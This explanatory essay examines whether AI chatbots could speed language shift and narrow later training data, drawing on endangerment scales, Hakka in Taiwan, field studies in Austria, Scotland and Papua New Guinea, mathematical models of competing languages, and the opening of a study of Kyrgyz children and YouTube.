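# Could AI-mediated communication speed up language shift and narrow the values in future training data?

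## Language shift, how endangerment is measured, and what AI might change

Language shift happens when a community replaces its own language with another, usually over two or three generations. Typically the grandparents speak the old language among themselves, the parents know both but bring up their children in the new one, and the grandchildren understand some of what their grandparents say but answer in the new one. The new language is called the dominant language because it has more power, institutions or speakers in that setting. Often it is English, but in Taiwan it is Mandarin and in Kyrgyzstan it is Russian.

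Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have begun to write, translate, study and look things up with large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text. These models tend to do the same task better in a language with a lot of digital text than in a low-resource language, which has little text or speech to learn from. If this gap leads people to write in the dominant language, or if the models lead everyone to write in much the same way, later models would learn from less varied text, and perhaps from a narrower range of values, meaning ideas of what is good or important. This is a conjecture, and testing it requires knowing what linguists count as language shift and how soon their measures would detect it.

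### Shift, borrowing and bilingualism

Communities usually give up a language gradually. Lewis and Simons (2010), in *Assessing Endangerment*, build on the work of the sociolinguist Joshua Fishman, who divided social life into domains of use. A domain is a recurring combination of people, place and topic, such as a family at dinner or a clerk and a customer at a counter, in which the community expects a particular language. When that expectation weakens, the language loses that use. After enough of these losses, parents may decide that another language will serve their children better, and the language begins to lose users too. Fishman held that the most important factor in language shift is intergenerational transmission, the passing of a language from parents to children at home.

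Borrowing words from another language is not language shift, and neither is bilingualism. A speaker of Hakka, the Chinese language of a large minority in Taiwan, is still speaking Hakka when using a Mandarin word for a new gadget, and English speakers adopted thousands of French words after 1066 without giving up English. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), written by an international group of linguists, notes several times that multilingualism need not lead to language loss. Many communities speak one language at home and another in offices and schools, an arrangement called diglossia, which can be stable. The warning sign is that parents and children start using the dominant language in everyday talk at home.

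Wang and Peng (2018), in *A Study on the Causes of Language Loss of Hakka*, also distinguish "shift", when people can still speak a language but use it less often and in fewer places, from "loss", when people never learned it. They describe a Hakka man born in 1958 who grew up speaking only Hakka outside school and, at eighteen, after two years in the city, was ashamed to admit he was Hakka. He could still speak the language, but the children of migrants like him often could not. The distinction matters for AI because a chatbot could plausibly change an adult's habits within months, whereas a community loses the ability to speak a language only as one generation replaces another.

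### Three scales and one language

Fishman's 1991 scale had eight levels. Lewis and Simons expanded it to thirteen to cover every known language, including dead ones, and matched each level to a UNESCO category. The language catalogue Ethnologue uses their version, the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS).

| Level | Label | Situation | UNESCO category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | International | People in many countries use it for many purposes | Safe |
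| 1 | National | Serves schools, work, media and government countrywide | Safe |
| 2 | Regional | Serves local media and government offices | Safe |
| 3 | Trade | Outsiders as well as insiders use it for work in the area | Safe |
| 4 | Educational | Public schools teach literacy in it | Safe |
| 5 | Written | All generations speak it and part of the community writes it | Safe |
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations speak it and children learn it first | Safe |
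| 6b | Threatened | All generations speak it, but only some parents pass it on | Vulnerable |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents can speak it with each other, but none pass it on | Definitely endangered |
| 8a | Moribund | Only grandparents still speak it actively | Severely endangered |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | Only grandparents or their elders know it, with little chance to use it | Critically endangered |
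| 9 | Dormant | It marks an ethnic identity, but nobody has more than symbolic command of it | Extinct |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody identifies with it any longer | Extinct |

UNESCO's own method has nine factors: transmission between generations, the absolute number of speakers, their share of the group, trends in existing domains, response to new domains and media, teaching materials, official policy, the community's own attitudes, and the state of documentation. Assessors grade each factor from 0 (worst) to 5 (best), except for the number of speakers, which they report as a figure. The experts advise against adding the grades up, and their worked example from Venezuela shows how a total would hide differences between languages' situations. Kari'ña gets 5 for official policy, since Venezuela protects its minority languages by law, but only 2 for transmission and 1 for new media. Sanima, a healthy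 language that its whole community speaks, gets 5 for transmission and 0 for teaching materials.

Lee and Van Way (2016), in *Assessing levels of endangerment in the Catalogue of Endangered Languages*, did want a single number, one that researchers could calculate even from patchy information. Their Language Endangerment Index has four factors, each graded from 0 (safe) to 5 (critical), so that here a high score is bad news. With T for transmission, N for number of speakers, S for the trend in speaker numbers and D for domains of use,

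index = (2T + N + S + D) / 25.

Transmission counts twice as much as any other factor. If a factor is unknown, the assessor leaves it out of both the points scored and the points possible, and reports a lower certainty. For example, a rating based only on a speaker count is 20% certain.

For *Assessing the Vitality of the Hakka Language*, Tiun (2023) asked 1,466 Hakka people in Taiwan in mid-2020 how well each age group around them spoke the language. About 77% called the over-60s fluent. The most common answer was "can communicate" for people aged 40 to 59 and "understands but can't speak" for those aged 20 to 39, and 70.5% thought that those under 20 knew almost no Hakka. The respondents were volunteers and over two fifths had worked in Hakka teaching, so these are informed impressions rather than test results. Both Tiun and Taiwan's Hakka Affairs Council give Hakka grade 2, severely endangered,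 on UNESCO's transmission factor. The Council used its own survey, in which only 15.5% of Hakka people spoke mainly Hakka with their children.

Hakka is harder to place on EGIDS. Lewis and Simons pair "severely endangered" with level 8a, where only grandparents remain active speakers. But many Hakka speakers in their forties and fifties can still hold a conversation, so level 7 fits better. Strictly, the 15.5% who do pass the language on would justify 6b.

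On the index, Tiun's description (some adults speak it, children don't) corresponds to T = 3. Taipei Times (2024) reported a university survey in which 11.2% of Taiwanese identified as Hakka and 1.4% spoke Hakka at home. In a population of about 23 million, 1.4% is about 300,000 home speakers, well over the 100,000 at which N drops to 0. Roughly one Hakka person in eight therefore uses the language at home, which suggests D = 4. Speaker numbers are falling steadily from about half the community, so S = 3. The sum is 13 out of 25, or 52%, in the middle band that the catalogue labels "endangered". Without the speaker count, the score would be 13 out of 20, or 65%, which is "severely endangered". A large population can therefore make a language look safer on the index than its use among children would suggest. The EGIDS level and the index score are not official ratings. Both come from comparing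 survey figures with the published descriptions, and a different assessor might place either slightly higher or lower.

Researchers have also used the EGIDS on Hakka outside Taiwan. *Assessing language vitality and analyzing factors behind language maintenance and language shift* (2025) applies it in Thailand, with a questionnaire survey of 3,442 people in 38 communities, and looks for social and geographic factors that affect shift there.

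Ethnologue lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) divides a slightly smaller total of 7,159 into 3,193 endangered languages (44%), 3,479 stable ones, and 487 that governments, schools and the media sustain. "Endangered" here means that children no longer routinely learn and use the language. Estimates of the pace of extinction differ much more. UNESCO's experts thought in 2003 that dominant languages might replace about 90% of all languages by 2100, an average of more than fifty a year, while the Catalogue of Endangered Languages found that only about four a year were actually going extinct. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a language can survive for decades among older speakers after children stop learning it, so most of the losses would come late.

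### Digital vitality

None of these scales was designed to describe how a language is used online. In 2013 the mathematical linguist András Kornai proposed a separate notion of digital vitality, which depends on whether people communicate in a language through digital media. An archive of recordings does not count. According to the summary in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), Kornai estimated that about 5% of languages were likely to achieve digital vitality, found that absence from Wikipedia was a strong sign that a language would not, and argued that digital extinction is largely independent of endangerment offline. A language that is widely spoken in person can therefore still be digitally extinct. *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (2025) describes an earlier series of European studies, from 2012, that judged at least 21 European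 languages to be in danger of "digital extinction". Estonian and Maltese, official languages of European states, were among those with hardly any technological support.

In 2022, Gary Simons, Abbey Thomas and Chad White built a five-level scale of digital language support by checking which languages appeared in 143 digital tools. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) describes the levels. A "still" language shows no sign of digital support, and an "emerging" one has some digital content or the means to encode its script. An "ascending" language also has spell-checking, localized software or machine translation. A "vital" one has several tools of each kind and some speech processing, and a "thriving" one also has virtual assistants. 33 languages, about 0.4% of languages, had full support.

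The scale records whether tools exist, but not how well they work or whether anyone uses them, which matter more for chatbots. A model may produce sentences in a language but misspell words, mix in words from the dominant language, or fail at the user's task.

### Why the scales would miss an effect of chatbots

A child born in the month of ChatGPT's release turned four in November 2026. It will not be clear until the 2040s or 2050s whether that child speaks a minority language fluently as an adult, let alone raises children in it, yet this is the kind of outcome the transmission factor measures. Tiun applies a related measure, the number of speakers under 20 divided by the number aged 20 to 39. Most people in both groups learned whatever Hakka they know before chatbots existed.

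Television, which came to Taiwan in 1962, gives an idea of the delay. Comparing people by decade of birth, Wang and Peng found the sharpest drop in fluent Hakka between those born in the 1960s and those born in the 1970s, from 77% to 49% in a 2004 survey. Two later surveys found the same drop, though it was smaller, at about 21 points. Wang and Peng attribute it to television because the 1970s children were the first to grow up with a set in most homes. But that argument rests on timing, and Hakka families were also leaving Hakka villages in large numbers in the same period. So even when the generational figures eventually change, they won't be enough on their own to show that AI was the cause.

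Administrative delays add to the biological lag, because news from remote communities travels slowly. Lewis and Simons note that the 2009 edition of Ethnologue listed, for the first time, 91 languages as having no known speakers, and they warn against assuming that all 91 had died in the four years since the previous edition.

Some indicators would change sooner, though each covers only part of the sequence. Researchers can ask parents in surveys which language they mainly speak with their small children, as the Hakka Affairs Council has done every few years, and can add a question about AI use. Assessors could regrade UNESCO's factor for new domains and media each year and count AI assistants as one of the domains. Researchers could also watch the same bilingual people at work and count how often they abandon their preferred language because the system failed them.

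One candidate for tracking text over time is each language's share of web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language models in 30 languages, uses the share in a single 2026 crawl as a proxy for how much pretraining data a language has. Successive crawls would give a series, but it would need careful interpretation, because a language's share can rise when somebody publishes thousands of machine-translated pages and can fall just because English grew faster. The digital support scale also has limits as a measure of change. Its maintainers rebuild it for each edition of Ethnologue, but *M-GATE* points out that the inventory of tools has grown, so levels from different editions are not directly comparable.

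### The conjecture as a chain

The conjecture is that bilingual people who find that an assistant does a task better in the dominant language will switch to that language for the task. If enough people switch for enough tasks, the minority language falls out of use in the domains those tasks belong to, and people write less in it. Developers then train the next models on less text in that language, so the performance gap persists or widens.

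The size of the effect depends on how strong each link is, and there are reasons to doubt every one. A gap in AI quality between languages can only move people away from a language in tasks they would otherwise have done in it. Hakka speakers, for example, have long written mostly in Mandarin, so a chatbot that writes better letters in Mandarin would displace little Hakka writing. However, UNESCO's experts argued that new media such as radio, television and the internet can harm a language without replacing it in any existing use, because a language with no place in the newest parts of life comes to seem irrelevant and its speakers grow ashamed of it. That is plausible for AI too, but it is a claim about prestige and needs separate evidence.

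Whether children learn a language also depends only loosely on the domains in which it is used. Some communities use different languages in different settings, a pattern called diglossia, so a family may consult an assistant in Mandarin all day and speak Hakka at supper.

The supply of training text in a language can shrink without language shift. An Estonian engineer who starts drafting her reports in English because her AI assistant is better at it produces less Estonian text, even if she always speaks Estonian to her children. Most endangered languages have so little writing that their disappearance would barely change a web crawl. If AI narrows the range of text that later models learn from, the larger losses in volume will probably come from medium-sized languages that people write regularly and still pass on to their children, which standard measures don't classify as endangered.

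A second route doesn't require anyone to change language. In AI-mediated communication, a model suggests, rewrites, translates or generates what people send to each other. If it nudges many writers toward the same phrases and the same view of a subject, their texts become less varied as a group, which is called homogenization. This can happen in English as easily as in Hakka. It also complicates the obvious remedy for the first route, a better Hakka assistant, which would give people more reason to use Hakka but also pass more of their Hakka through a single model.

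### Chang's framework for Hakka

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) combines both routes in one framework, using Hakka as the example. It is a conceptual research note with no new data, published in the newsletter of the Consortium of Global Hakka Studies. Chang, who works at National United University in Taiwan, proposes that people switch from Hakka to Mandarin or English for convenience, but describes this mechanism as not yet observed.

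The framework has four mechanisms, which may operate together and in no fixed order. *Representational asymmetry* is unequal coverage in the data, both between languages and within one. For example, a Hakka collection full of official documents in a single dialect would leave out most of how people talk. *Functional exclusion* occurs when speakers cannot complete a task in their language, or can do so only after tiresome corrections. *Homogenizing transformation* occurs when a model, in rewriting or translating, smooths away features such as dialect words, kinship terms and forms of politeness. *Recursive marginalization* occurs when later models train on text that carries these effects. It is related to model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare forms.

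Chang derives eight propositions. One predicts that gaps in performance and in fidelity to dialects grow as resources become more unequal. The first route depends on the proposition that when AI performs worse in a minority language, more of the people who are able and willing to use that language will switch to another, even after researchers control for proficiency, the type of task and earlier preferences. These conditions are well chosen because bilingual people often switch languages for their own reasons, and Chang counts as harm only the extra switching that poor support causes among people who would rather have continued in the minority language. An experiment could isolate this effect by randomly assigning Hakka speakers to a weaker or a stronger Hakka system and recording the language in which they finish the task. Chang also asks for long follow-up, since enthusiasm for a new tool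 may wear off.

If AI homogenizes language, rewrites by a model that favours dominant norms should contain fewer dialect and cultural markers than the human originals, even where the meaning survives. The closest evidence Chang cites is from Sourati and colleagues, who found across more than 880,000 texts that rewriting with language models reduced variation in complexity and weakened cues to the writer's identity while keeping the content. Chang says explicitly that this does not establish the same effect in Hakka. Researchers could test for it by having several models rewrite texts from different Hakka dialects, with and without a request for standard language, and asking speakers of each dialect what the rewrites left out.

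The proposition about feedback is the hardest to test. It predicts that as people write less and uniform machine text is reused more, later collections will cover less variety, unless human contributions or changes in governance interrupt the process. A researcher who found no decline could always attribute that to some interruption. To make the prediction testable, someone would have to specify beforehand how much new human writing in Hakka would be enough to cancel the effect.

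The remaining propositions concern what might counter these effects. Chang expects systems built on varied and well-documented Hakka sources to keep more dialect features than equally accurate systems without them, and expects culturally important errors to be found sooner where the community has real authority over evaluation and correction. Better systems of this kind should be associated with more use of the language, though users' abilities and institutions may limit the gain. Among services that raise use equally, speakers should have more trust in those that leave room for dialects and community decisions. More Hakka text would not be enough to confirm any of this, since machines can produce it, so Chang wants to know who is writing, for what tasks and in which dialects. Even if AI adds to the uses of Hakka, Chang does not expect it to replace parents who speak the language to their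 children.

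## How communities changed language before AI

Long before chatbots, parents in many places stopped speaking their own language to their children, and occasionally a researcher was living in the community at the time. Three field studies, from Austria, Scotland and Papua New Guinea, are detailed enough to establish who stopped using the language with whom, though the researchers did not all find the same cause.

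### Three field studies

Oberwart is a town in Burgenland, a province that passed from Hungary to Austria in 1921. Its Hungarian speakers had lived among German-speaking neighbours since the sixteenth century, and most came to speak both languages. When the anthropologist Susan Gal did fieldwork there in 1974, bilinguals made up about a quarter of the population of just over 5,000. For *Peasant Men Can't Get Wives*, Gal (1978) asked 18 women and 14 men which language they used with each of eleven types of listener, from God and their grandparents to officials and doctors. She also observed their conversations, and their language choices matched their answers almost nine times in ten.

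About 95% of the answers fitted a single scale. People who spoke German with one kind of partner nearly always spoke it with every kind further along the list. Two women aged 59 and 64 spoke Hungarian to everybody, including the doctor. A girl of fourteen prayed in Hungarian, mixed the languages with her grandparents' generation and spoke German to everyone else. German had replaced Hungarian in one relationship at a time, after a period in each when people used both. Gal also used historical evidence to rule out the possibility that people simply began to speak more Hungarian as they grew older.

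Gal traced the change to work. Until the Second World War most of these families were peasants, but by 1972 only about a third of the bilinguals made their living from farming alone. The others worked in factories and on building sites where only German was used. Hungarian became associated with peasant life, which young people no longer respected. Gal measured each person's ties to peasant life by counting how many of the people they talked to in a week came from households with a cow or a pig. People with more of these contacts spoke more Hungarian.

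Young women were the exception, since they spoke German however many peasants they knew. A peasant's wife milked, hoed and fed pigs all day, often under her mother-in-law's orders, and the young women of Oberwart did not want that life. The marriage register shows that they avoided it. Women from the community accounted for 87% of bilingual peasant men's marriages between 1911 and 1940, but none between 1961 and 1972. The men found wives in nearby German-speaking villages instead, and their children rarely learned Hungarian. So the young men who used the most Hungarian were the least likely to have children who spoke it. Gal chose her 32 informants to cover a range of ages and social circles, so her interviews are better evidence of the pattern of the change than of how common each stage was. The marriage register, however, covers the whole town.

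The fishing families of East Sutherland, on the north-east coast of Scotland, spoke Gaelic. When the linguist Nancy Dorian began visiting the villages of Brora, Golspie and Embo in the 1960s, she found more than 200 speakers. Dorian (2012) writes in *When a language dies* that the decline of the fishing industry between the two World Wars left these dialects heading for extinction. The former fishing families still spoke fluent Gaelic well into the second half of the century, but nobody now speaks the dialects fluently as a mother tongue. Gaelic.co's *Nancy Dorian's "Greatest Hits"* (2015) quotes her as saying that Gaelic there was dying "above all by transmission failure", and not because people who had grown up with it stopped using it. For many older people it was still the stronger of their two languages. Dorian called younger people with an incomplete command of it "semi-speakers".

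Dorian also compared these families with the Old Order Amish in the United States, who have kept their minority language. She concluded that a home language lasted "so long as people lived, worked, and married among themselves". The Scottish case fits, since the families lost their shared work when fishing ended. But the anthropologist Don Kulick quotes her rule to disagree with it. His *Language Shift as Cultural Reproduction* (1992) describes Gapun, a village of about a hundred people surrounded by rainforest and swamp in Papua New Guinea, where he lived in 1986 and 1987. Only 89 people in the world spoke its language, Taiap. The nearest village was two hours away, hardly anyone had moved in or out, and the villagers fed themselves by gardening, hunting and processing sago. In ten of the sixteen married couples, both partners were Taiap speakers who had grown up there. Yet no child under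 ten actively used Taiap. The children spoke Tok Pisin, a national language that had developed on colonial plantations. Their parents valued Taiap, wanted them to learn it and could not understand why they weren't.

Kulick explains the shift to Tok Pisin through two sides that the villagers see in every person. *Hed* is stubborn self-will, which they associate with small children and women, and *save* is knowledge and social good sense, which they associate with men. Two men who had worked on a plantation near Rabaul brought Tok Pisin home around the start of the First World War. Men then used it in their speeches in the men's house, where they displayed their *save*, and after the Second World War it also became the language of the Catholic mission. The villagers believed it was the white people's own language and hoped it would give them access to white people's wealth. Women began learning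 it only in the late 1940s and 1950s, by which time Taiap had become the language of women, ancestors and public quarrels. After that, anyone who wanted to sound sensible had a reason to use more Tok Pisin.

Language Hat's *How a Language Dies* quotes Kulick's later book on how the change reached the children. White overseers had given the labourers orders in Tok Pisin. Back home, the men gave orders in it to boys and to their wives, and eventually mothers used it to send their children for firewood. Adults in Gapun otherwise don't talk much to small children, so orders were probably a large part of what adults said to them. Literary Hub's *Why does a language die*, an extract from the same book, reports that thirty years after Kulick's first visit, the village had grown to about 200 people and had about 45 speakers of its own language.

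In all three places older people kept using their language, but the young had lost it to different degrees. Young people in Oberwart could still speak Hungarian and often did so with their elders, though the children of marriages with German speakers rarely learned it. In Gapun even the children of two Taiap speakers grew up speaking Tok Pisin. Parents in Oberwart boasted that no Hungarian "cut into" their children's German, whereas nobody in Gapun decided on the change. Marriage to outsiders sped up the change in Oberwart but had little to do with it in Gapun. Paid work is part of each explanation, though in Gapun it acted mainly through a few men who had left for the plantations two generations earlier. Prestige is the most persuasive common cause, at least in Oberwart and Gapun, where speaking the new language was a way of being modern. But each explanation comes from one researcher in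 one place, and three cases cannot show how often any of these causes operates.

### What predicts endangerment worldwide

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) compared 6,511 languages, over 90% of those spoken in the world. They took each language's level on EGIDS, a scale of language endangerment, and merged levels 1 to 6a into a single "stable" level. They then looked for the best predictors of a language's level among 51 variables, ranging from speaker numbers and school policy to rainfall. By their count, 37% of the languages were endangered or no longer spoken.

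Neighbouring and related languages tend to share a history, so counting each as independent evidence can produce false correlations. Income and linguistic diversity, for instance, both vary with latitude, so a study could easily find a link between income and endangerment even if neither affected the other. Bromham and colleagues therefore accounted in their model for how closely related the languages were, how far apart they were and whether their territories touched. They selected predictors using two thirds of the languages and tested them on the rest.

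The best model explained 34% of the variation in language endangerment. Languages were more endangered when they had fewer first-language speakers or were in areas where many other languages were endangered. They were also more endangered in areas with more roads and in countries where people spent more years at school. National income, life expectancy and urbanization didn't show the same link, so economic development alone doesn't explain the results for roads and schooling.

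Languages that bordered or overlapped with more neighbouring languages were, on average, less endangered. Languages on islands or in rough terrain were no safer than others. Gapun's history fits this pattern. Before the war, its people commonly learned the languages of other villages and kept their own. When Tok Pisin arrived, they gave up those other languages first.

The finding on roads fits Gapun less well. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads bring commerce and central government to remote places, and they cite earlier work in which the lack of roads protected languages in Papua New Guinea from Tok Pisin. Gapun had only footpaths and narrow waterways, but Tok Pisin still spread there. A correlation across thousands of languages can hold despite many exceptions, but a road doesn't cause shift by itself. It makes things like leaving for work or dealing with officials more likely,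 and these can also happen without a road.

Schooling is more directly relevant to AI, but the data on it are cruder. Bromham and colleagues had only national averages, so every language of Papua New Guinea gets much the same figure. Their result therefore can't show that the children who spend longer at school are the ones who lose their language. But a local study they cite found that, in one Aboriginal community in northern Australia, people with more schooling used fewer elements of the Indigenous language. The global analysis found no protective effect of laws providing for teaching in minority languages, perhaps because such laws differ so much in aim and in how schools apply them. The United States' Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, treated children's first languages mainly as a bridge to English.

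The study also measures today's roads and schools, but many languages declined because of past massacres, or because governments took children from their parents or punished them for speaking their language. None of this appears in the data. Bromham, Bowern and Sarmento Cabral (2023), in *Language endangerment*, accept that global comparisons will miss such local processes. They also show that speaker numbers can mislead. Neko, a Papua New Guinean language with around 650 speakers, is stable, while Domari, with over a quarter of a million across the Middle East and North Africa, is severely endangered. An earlier global study, *Global distribution and drivers of language extinction risk* (Amano and colleagues, 2014), relied on records of falling speaker numbers and so could include only 9% of languages.

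These correlations are most useful for ruling out simple explanations. For example, the languages with the most neighbours are not in the worst condition, as they should be if contact with another language were enough to cause shift. The correlations are much less useful for predicting what would happen if someone built a road or closed a school, and even less so for predicting the effect of introducing a chatbot.

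Bromham and colleagues forecast language loss by calculating, for languages that children are no longer fully acquiring, how many current speakers would still be alive in 40 and 80 years. They predict that the rate of loss will at least triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month, and that over 1,500 languages will have no first-language speakers by 2100. They assume that nobody revives a declining language and that every stable language stays stable, so the forecast doesn't account for AI either speeding up or slowing the loss. Most of the predicted losses follow from failures to pass languages on to children that began before ChatGPT existed. Any estimate of how much language loss AI causes later this century would have to exclude them.

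### A model of two competing languages

In 2003 the mathematicians Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz proposed a simple model of how one language replaces another. In the model, everyone speaks exactly one of two languages. The dominant language's share of speakers is x, and the minority language's share is 1 − x. The dominant language also has a status s, between 0 and 1, which represents the social and economic advantages of speaking it. The minority language's status is 1 − s.

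Abrams and Strogatz assumed that people are more likely to adopt a language if it has more speakers and higher status. In a short period, each minority speaker moves to the dominant language at the rate c·x^a·s, where c sets the time scale and the exponent a controls how strongly numbers matter. Each dominant speaker moves the other way at the rate c·(1 − x)^a·(1 − s). Multiplying each rate by the size of the group that people are leaving, and subtracting the losses from the gains, gives

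dx/dt = (1 − x)·c·x^a·s − x·c·(1 − x)^a·(1 − s).

They fitted this to 42 datasets, including Scottish Gaelic and Welsh against English and Quechua against Spanish. The Gaelic figures came from Sutherland, the county where Dorian worked. For Quechua, they reconstructed the decline from the share of Catholic masses in the language, as a University of Illinois blog post points out. The exponent was 1.31 ± 0.25, which they thought surprisingly constant across such different places.

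When the exponent a is above 1, a language's pull falls faster than its share of speakers. Halving the share cuts the pull to about 40% of what it was, since 0.5^1.31 ≈ 0.40. A language therefore becomes harder to sustain as it shrinks. According to *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021), the model always ends with one language extinct if a is 1 or more, and with both coexisting if it is less. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages from a physical and mathematical perspective* (2017) describes the fitted value as bad news for minority languages. But the lower end of the range, 1.06, is close to 1, below which the model predicts coexistence.

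The effect of status is easiest to see when each language has half the speakers. At x = 0.5 the terms for numbers are equal on both sides, and the equation reduces to

dx/dt = c·0.5^(a+1)·(2s − 1).

The last factor is 0.2 if s = 0.6 and 0.4 if s = 0.7. Raising the dominant language's status from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore doubles the rate of shift, whatever the value of a. The same increase has less effect when most people already speak the dominant language. At x = 0.9, with a = 1.31, it speeds up the shift by only about 38%.

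Status also decides which language wins. Setting dx/dt to zero gives a tipping point at

x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a−1)).

With s = 0.6 and a = 1.31, the higher-status language takes over once it has about 21% of speakers. With s = 0.7, it needs only about 6%.

The example shows only that if AI did change the relative status of two languages, a modest change could have a large effect, and that the effect would be greatest where the outcome was still open. It doesn't predict that a chatbot that works better in the dominant language would raise s from 0.6 to 0.7. Any effect of AI on s is an assumption that nobody has tested by measurement. Researchers also infer s from the decline that the model is supposed to explain, so they can't convert a difference in quality between two chatbots into a change in s. A change in status could equally favor the endangered language, and *Statistical physics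 of social dynamics* (2007) lists raising that language's status as an effective intervention in the same model.

### Adding bilinguals

The model's obvious fault is that it leaves out bilinguals, and every adult in Gal's sample was bilingual. In 2005 Jorge Mira and Ángel Paredes added a bilingual group and a parameter k, the probability that a monolingual speaker lost from the population is replaced by a bilingual rather than by a monolingual speaker of the other language. When k = 0, the model reduces to the original.

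Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010), in *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, explored what follows. Let x be the share who speak only the dominant language, y the share who speak only the minority language, and b the share who speak both. The rate at which bilinguals replace people who speak only the minority language is

c·k·s·(1 − y)^a.

The term (1 − y) covers everyone who speaks the dominant language, bilinguals included. People who speak only the dominant language replace both bilinguals and speakers of only the minority language at the rate

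c·(1 − k)·s·(1 − y)^a,

and matching terms describe movement the other way. A high k therefore helps the minority language twice, by producing more bilinguals and by slowing their disappearance. Mira and colleagues also interpret the equations differently from the usual story of people switching. Adults don't forget their mother tongue, so the model mostly describes new generations replacing old ones, which is much closer to what Dorian saw.

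They ran the model from 10,000 random starting points for each combination of s and k, keeping a at 1.31. Both languages could survive indefinitely only alongside a stable bilingual group, which required k to be above about 0.35. The more unequal the languages' status, the higher k generally had to be. In some cases a tiny difference at the start decided the result. For example, the minority language died out when 84% of people initially spoke only the dominant language and 15% only the minority one, but survived when 83% spoke only the dominant one.

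For Galician, which competes with Castilian Spanish in north-west Spain, the fitted values were k = 0.80 and a status of only 0.26. The model predicts that Galician will disappear, but so slowly that about half the population will still be bilingual at the end of this century.

Mira and colleagues interpret k as the similarity between the two languages, which is hard to reconcile with the field studies. Hungarian and German are unrelated, yet people in Oberwart were stably bilingual for generations before the shift. The older villagers of Gapun also spoke languages unrelated to Taiap. Whether a child grows up bilingual seems to depend at least as much on whom the family talks to and what it wants for the child. In LINGUIST List's *models of language survival*, a reposted news article, the linguist David Crystal similarly objects that the modellers left out important social variables. He gives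 the example of Welsh, which recovered somewhat after two Language Acts and a good deal of activism. The model assumes that status stays fixed, so it cannot account for this recovery.

Other versions of the model differ in how much bilinguals help languages coexist. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* describes one in which coexistence still requires a below 1, and criticizes such models for treating learning and forgetting a language as equally likely. Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence*, add memory and learning to the original model. These act as thresholds on each language's share of speakers, and both languages can then survive. Whether a model predicts that a minority language will die out therefore depends heavily on how it represents learning, and AI might affect language learning.

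### Which of these causes AI could affect

An AI assistant would have little influence over several of these causes. It cannot bring back the herring or make farm life attractive to young women in Oberwart, and it has no bearing on the massacres and school punishments that caused other languages to lose speakers. It might affect migration and marriage indirectly by changing which jobs require the dominant language, but that effect would be hard to separate from those of everything else that changes jobs.

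AI is most likely to influence language shift through prestige. Tok Pisin gained ground in Gapun because villagers saw it as the language of knowledge, and an assistant that answers well in English but makes mistakes in Hakka could give children a similar impression of English. The comparison is limited because the mission, the colonial administration and the hope of great wealth also encouraged people to speak Tok Pisin. Even with those pressures, about seventy years passed between the first men's return from the plantation and the generation of children who didn't speak Taiap.

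Schooling can also harm minority languages. If pupils do their homework with an AI tutor that works properly only in the national language, they get more of whatever causes that harm. A good tutor in the home language could do the reverse, though the weak record of bilingual education laws suggests that availability alone is not enough to get people to use such teaching.

Gal's interviews give a reason to expect that adults' use of chatbots will have little effect on language shift. In Oberwart, people chose their language according to whom they were talking to, and the place and purpose of the conversation hardly mattered. If that holds more widely, using German with a machine need not change the language people use with their relatives. A language can do well without ever entering modern domains if families speak it. In a comment on Language Hat, David Eddyshaw gives the example of Kusaal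 in West Africa, which schools have hardly ever used but which now has more speakers than ever. The example is informal but fits the field studies. The risk is greater if a small child talks to an AI assistant every day, or if the assistant changes the language parents use to give their children orders.

The same evidence should temper hopes that AI will rescue endangered languages. Koc (2025), in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation*, lists transcription, archives, translation and virtual tutors among the ways it could help. A tutor might be valuable to people whose grandparents were the last speakers and who have nobody left to learn from. But the children of Gapun in 1987 grew up speaking Tok Pisin even though almost every adult in the village knew Taiap.

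## Kyrgyz children and YouTube's recommendations

In Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, many children answer their Kyrgyz-speaking parents in Russian, and the parents often blame YouTube. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the site steers Kyrgyz children away from their own language. Unlike a chatbot, YouTube's recommender system writes nothing itself; it ranks uploaded videos and chooses which to show next. But the study measured which languages an algorithm offered to children, and members of the team had already spent months with families whose children used the site.

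### Russian and Kyrgyz in the capital

Kyrgyz families were learning Russian through schools and jobs long before they heard it on screens. Soviet schools made it compulsory, universities worked mainly in it, and advancing in the government or the Party required it. Kyrgyz became the state language in 1989, two years before independence, but Russian also has official status and is still the common language of the cities. McDermott (2019), in *Raising Little Russians*, puts the number of Kyrgyz speakers at about 3.8 million in a country of six million. Only 482,000 people gave Russian as their first language in the 2009 census, though most of the population speaks it as a second language.

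A nationally representative survey by Agadjanian and Nedoluzhko found that people know and use more Russian where their community is more ethnically mixed. Bishkek is ethnically mixed. In 2009, about 66% of its residents were ethnic Kyrgyz, and 23% called Russian their native language. Speakers of either language can face contempt there. City people stereotype those who speak only Kyrgyz as backward villagers, and relatives call Kyrgyz children who prefer Russian "little Russians" and expect them to grow up selfish. Oxus Society's *The Fight for the Right to Speak Kyrgyz in Kyrgyzstan's Capital* describes a pizza restaurant whose manager cited company rules when a customer asked to sing a Kyrgyz song at karaoke.

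Many parents still choose Russian for their children's education. About 147,000 children started school in 2026, and 40% of them entered Russian-language classes, according to *Балдар орусча сүйлөп, эне тилин унута баштады*, a September 2026 report from Azattyk, Radio Free Europe's Kyrgyz service. That is several times the share of the population whose first language is Russian.

### Eight months with fifteen families

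Before the audit, the team spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families who had moved to Bishkek within the last two generations. The families had 46 children, aged nine months to sixteen years. The researchers found the families through personal contacts, so the sample is not random. They joined the families for meals and homework, interviewed them, and made more than 100 hours of recordings.

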